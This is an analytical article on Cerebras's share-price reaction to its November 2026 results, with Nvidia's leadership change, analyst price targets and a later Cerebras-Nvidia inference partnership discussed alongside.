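Reuters calculated that the rally would add nearly $4 billion to Cerebras's market value if it lasted. The sum uses roughly 240 million shares:

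**17% of $97.75 = $16.62 a share**

**$16.62 × 240 million shares = $3.99 billion**

The shares closed up $10.97, a gain of about $2.6 billion in market value and a third less than the headlines implied. Anyone who bought at $115 in the first few minutes of trading had lost more than 5% by the close.

Investors traded 36.2 million shares on Friday, more than four times the usual number and slightly more than Cerebras had sold in its offering. The closing price therefore reflects far more trading than the evening quotes do, and is the better measure of what investors thought of the results.

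### Nvidia's chief executive resigns

Cerebras reported its results on the day its largest rival, Nvidia, lost its chief executive. According to Almazora (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears*, Huang resigned that morning after 33 years running the company and also left the board, following weeks of damaging reports about his private life. Finance chief Colette Kress took over temporarily, and the research firm Bernstein halved its price target for Nvidia.

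Nvidia's shares fell more than 14% at the opening (Tangermann, *It’s a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*, 2026). Around that time, the company had lost about $800 billion of market value in a week (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*, 2026). The shares then recovered most of the day's loss and closed down 4.34% at $166.19 (AiSeek, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns; shares briefly fall more than 14%*, 2026).

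Some investors evidently thought trouble at Nvidia could be good for its competitors. AMD and Broadcom, which also make AI chips, each rose more than 5% that day, 每日经济新闻 reported. But Cerebras fell about 4% in the same session, over six and a half hours in which investors knew about Huang's resignation but not yet about Cerebras's results. The jump began within minutes of the results. It is hard to see how the resignation could have caused it directly.

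Reuters suggested a less direct connection, in which the results calmed worries about AI spending that Huang's exit had made worse. 东方财富网's *英伟达劲敌”盘后大涨17%！Cerebras业绩大幅超预期 拿下微软订单* (2026) also cited worries about American voters' opposition to new data centers, and treated the forecasts as a sign that demand for AI computing was holding up. Good news may well have a larger effect on nervous investors. However, shares in other AI companies had begun to recover before Cerebras reported. An index of US chip shares rose more than 5% on 10 November, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, rose more than 24% the next day.

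The wider market did little to lift the shares on the 13th either. Early in the session Apple reached a record high, while an index of Chinese companies listed in the United States fell more than 0.5%. Market movements could explain some of Cerebras's fall from the morning high to the close, but not the 12% gain in twelve minutes on Thursday evening.

### Forecasts, profit and Microsoft

That leaves the company's own news, of which the forecasts were the most valuable to an investor. The midpoint of the fourth-quarter revenue range was 18% above the consensus. The midpoint of the new range for 2026 was 7% above the $887.04 million that analysts had expected, even though most of the year was already over. Cerebras also expected to break even on operations in the fourth quarter, much earlier than its August forecasts had implied.

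The core profit got more attention, and Reuters put it in the headline, although most of the surprise probably came from interest. An investor who traded on the headline on Thursday evening could have learned this by Friday afternoon, which may be one reason the shares fell from their high and lost half of their gain. Wheatley thought progress toward profitability impressed investors more than growth did, and he cited the operating margin rather than the profit.

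It is hard to credit the Microsoft agreement with much of the rise, because investors had no way to quantify it. Microsoft's name has some value by itself, since the company can choose among many suppliers.

The stock rallied on Thursday evening despite the delays to the OpenAI contract, possibly in part because of how chief executive Andrew Feldman described them. 东方财富网 reported that he told analysts OpenAI had bought more than in the second quarter, and that Cerebras lacked the capacity to support a large-scale launch of the Ultrafast service OpenAI had announced in August. That was less worrying than the possibility, raised in the autumn, that OpenAI no longer needed Cerebras.

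### Why November differed from June and August

Cerebras beat the revenue consensus by similar percentages in all three of its quarterly reports as a listed company, but the shares fell after the first two.

| | June report | August report | November report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core revenue, compared with consensus | +6% | +8% | +8% |
| Forecast revenue for the next quarter, compared with the quarter just reported | +1% | +2% to +3% | +34% to +43% |
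| Forecast core gross margin for the next quarter, compared with the quarter just reported | down 9 to 11 points | down 1 to 3 points | up 6 to 8 points |
| Share price before the report | above $185 | above $185 | 47% below $185 |
| Reaction in late trading | −11% | −16% | +12% to +18% |

Cerebras's shares moved mainly on the outlook for the coming quarter. Reported growth was highest in August, when the shares did worst. Companies publish results six weeks after a quarter ends, so investors are mostly paying for what comes next. The outlook in June and August was for a nearly flat quarter with lower margins, while in November it was for a much larger quarter with higher margins, due to end in seven weeks.

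GAAP revenue was 7% below the consensus in August and 2% below it in November, and at least one news site called the November figure a miss. The shares still rose in November, which slightly weakens the idea that confusion between GAAP and core revenue caused the August fall.

Investors also had much less to lose in November, because the share price assumed much less growth than it had in June. Between the two reports, the price fell by 57%, from $227 to $98, while the company's revenue forecast for 2026 rose by 10%. The June price had assumed several years of very fast growth, so merely good results were not enough to justify it.

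Three reports are too few to tell these explanations apart, because the forecast and the starting price both changed in November. The forecast seems to better explain why the shares rose. A low price makes a rise easier, but it had not stopped the shares from falling for most of October.

### Analysts keep their ratings and cut their targets

On the day the shares rose 11%, UBS and Needham cut their price targets but kept their Buy ratings. A price target is the price an analyst expects a share to reach, usually within a year. UBS cut its target from $250 to $155 and Needham cut its from $300 to $200, according to Griffin. Wedbush set a target of $205 the same day.

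The old targets dated from when the shares cost more than $200, which helps explain why analysts cut them despite such good forecasts. Analysts often leave a target alone until the next quarterly report and then bring it closer to the market price. They also had reason to expect less from 2027 because of the delays in opening data centers. Even the new UBS target was 43% above Friday's close, but it was 16% below the offer price. UBS was therefore recommending the shares without expecting investors from the May offering to recover their money within the forecast period.

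A few ratings were negative. Weiss Ratings had lowered its grade from D to D− on 4 November, both of which mean "sell", and InTickers rated the shares a Sell on 15 November. Of the 14 ratings that Griffin counted, 12 were Buy or Strong Buy, one was Hold and one was Sell.

The average target in that count was $237.80. By 1 December the median target among 13 analysts was $207, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). The higher average probably includes some targets from the summer, such as the $300 that Rosenblatt Securities repeated in August. A few very high targets also raise an average more than a median.

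Neither figure is much use as a prediction. The median target of $207 was more than twice the share price at the end of November, and analysts had been just as favorable in June, before the shares lost more than half their value. The targets are more useful as a measure of disagreement. UBS and Rosenblatt both recommended buying, but one's target was nearly double the other's, and Morgan Stanley's optimistic and pessimistic cases were even further apart.

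### The gain disappears

By Friday, 27 November, the shares had fallen to $94.24, nearly 4% below their close before the results and 13% below their close after. They rose 5.65% on Monday to $99.56, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026). That was 46% below the offer price and left only $1.81 of the $10.97 gain from 13 November.

No single event clearly explains the decline. Cerebras published no further results in those two weeks, and several causes are plausible:

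- Employees and other insiders may have sold. The standard lock-up had ended around 9 November, but companies usually forbid their staff to trade in the weeks before results, so for many of them the first chance to sell would have come just after the report.
- Investors may have wanted cash for Anthropic's offering. They had reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as the AI developer was selling, and some of the money could have come from other AI holdings.
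- Worries about OpenAI continued, since its right to cancel late capacity could begin as early as the end of November.

The first explanation fits the timing of the insiders' first opportunity to sell, but there is no count of their sales to support it. The same problem arose with the October fall.

The $14 loss over nine trading days may not have a large cause, as it is not remarkable for a stock that moves this much. EconoTimes put the shares' "average true range" over 14 trading days at $11.04. This measures how far a price typically moves in a day, including any jump from the previous close. So Cerebras shares were moving by about 11% of their value on an average day, as much as the entire gain that followed the results. The average includes 13 November, an unusually volatile day, but without it the figure would still be roughly $10.

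Because the price was moving so much, the lost gain also doesn't show whether investors had changed their minds about the forecasts.

### The partnership with Nvidia

On 1 December Cerebras and Nvidia announced that they would combine their machines for inference. Nvidia's GPUs process the prompt and Cerebras's wafers generate the output, the same split Cerebras had already arranged with AMD and Amazon. The first version connects Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, to Cerebras's CS-3. Nvidia's open-source software, Dynamo, coordinates the two stages.

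In its announcement, NVIDIA (2026) called this a multiyear collaboration and gave the following plan:

- The service will be available in Cerebras's own cloud before the end of 2026, and installation in customers' data centers has already begun.
- In 2027 the companies will extend the design to Nvidia's next generation of racks, Vera Rubin, and to Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5.
- They are exploring whether Cerebras's machines could use Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links (NVLink Fusion) and its open rack design (MGX).

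Cerebras has also drawn up a reference design, a blueprint for data center operators who want to connect the two kinds of machine. When inference is split between machines, the right ratio of GPUs to wafers depends on how long the prompts and answers are, so with a fixed ratio one side would often be idle. To deal with this, operators can move GPUs between reading prompts and other work as demand changes.

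The companies disclosed no financial terms. They did not announce an order from Nvidia, an investment or a minimum volume, and the announcement does not describe the arrangement as exclusive.

The shares rose more than 9% before the opening and were up 26.67%, at $126.11, by 10:40 a.m. At different times during the day, news organizations reported gains of 19% (Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal*, 2026), 25% and 26%. Nvidia's shares rose about 3%. Cerebras closed 17.29% higher, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026), which works out to about $116.77. As on 13 November, the gain at the close was much smaller than the gain in the morning.

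That close was 19% above the price before the results and 37% below the offer price. Cerebras's market value was then about $28.4 billion, based on InTickers's count of 243 million shares.

Investors therefore added about $4.2 billion to Cerebras's value for a partnership with no disclosed revenue, after adding $2.6 billion for good quarterly results and higher forecasts. The partnership may have mattered more to them because it eased fears of competition from Nvidia, which could afford to build its own fast inference machines and sell them to every customer Cerebras hopes to win. The autumn reports about OpenAI's Ultrafast mode had suggested that Nvidia was already doing this. Barron's wrote that the deal had turned Cerebras's biggest threat into an ally. Nvidia also presumably thinks some customers want Cerebras's machines, since it is willing to connect its racks to them.

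Tom O'Malley, an analyst at Barclays, took this view, writing that the deal was further evidence against the belief that Cerebras's product was a "flash in the pan" or technically flawed, and that it would open up a larger group of customers. The larger group of customers matters more for revenue. Many data centers already contain Nvidia GPUs, and their owners could now add Cerebras machines for the output stage without replacing them. Like Amazon's deal, such deals would not have to wait for Cerebras's own data centers.

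The research site GuruFocus accepted that the deal validated the technology but pointed out that it was "not yet revenue". It called the valuation rich, at about 32 times the revenue Cerebras expected for 2026, based on the morning's share price. At the closing price, the multiple was about 30.

Cerebras's shares were also more expensive than its rivals' relative to profits. BNN Bloomberg put them at 53 times expected earnings for the next 12 months, against 34 for Intel, 25 for AMD and just under 10 for Nvidia. If the ratio uses the 30 November close, analysts expected Cerebras to earn about $1.86 a share, or roughly $450 million. That is nearly four times the third quarter's annualized core profit, so even before the partnership raised the share price, it depended heavily on the growth planned for 2027.

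Cerebras still competes with Nvidia, its new partner. Nvidia still has its license for Groq's fast inference technology, and nothing in the announcement prevents it from offering customers its own machines for both stages. The partnership makes it easier for customers with Nvidia GPUs to try Cerebras, but it could also help them switch to an all-Nvidia system later, since they would already have the GPUs and the coordinating software.
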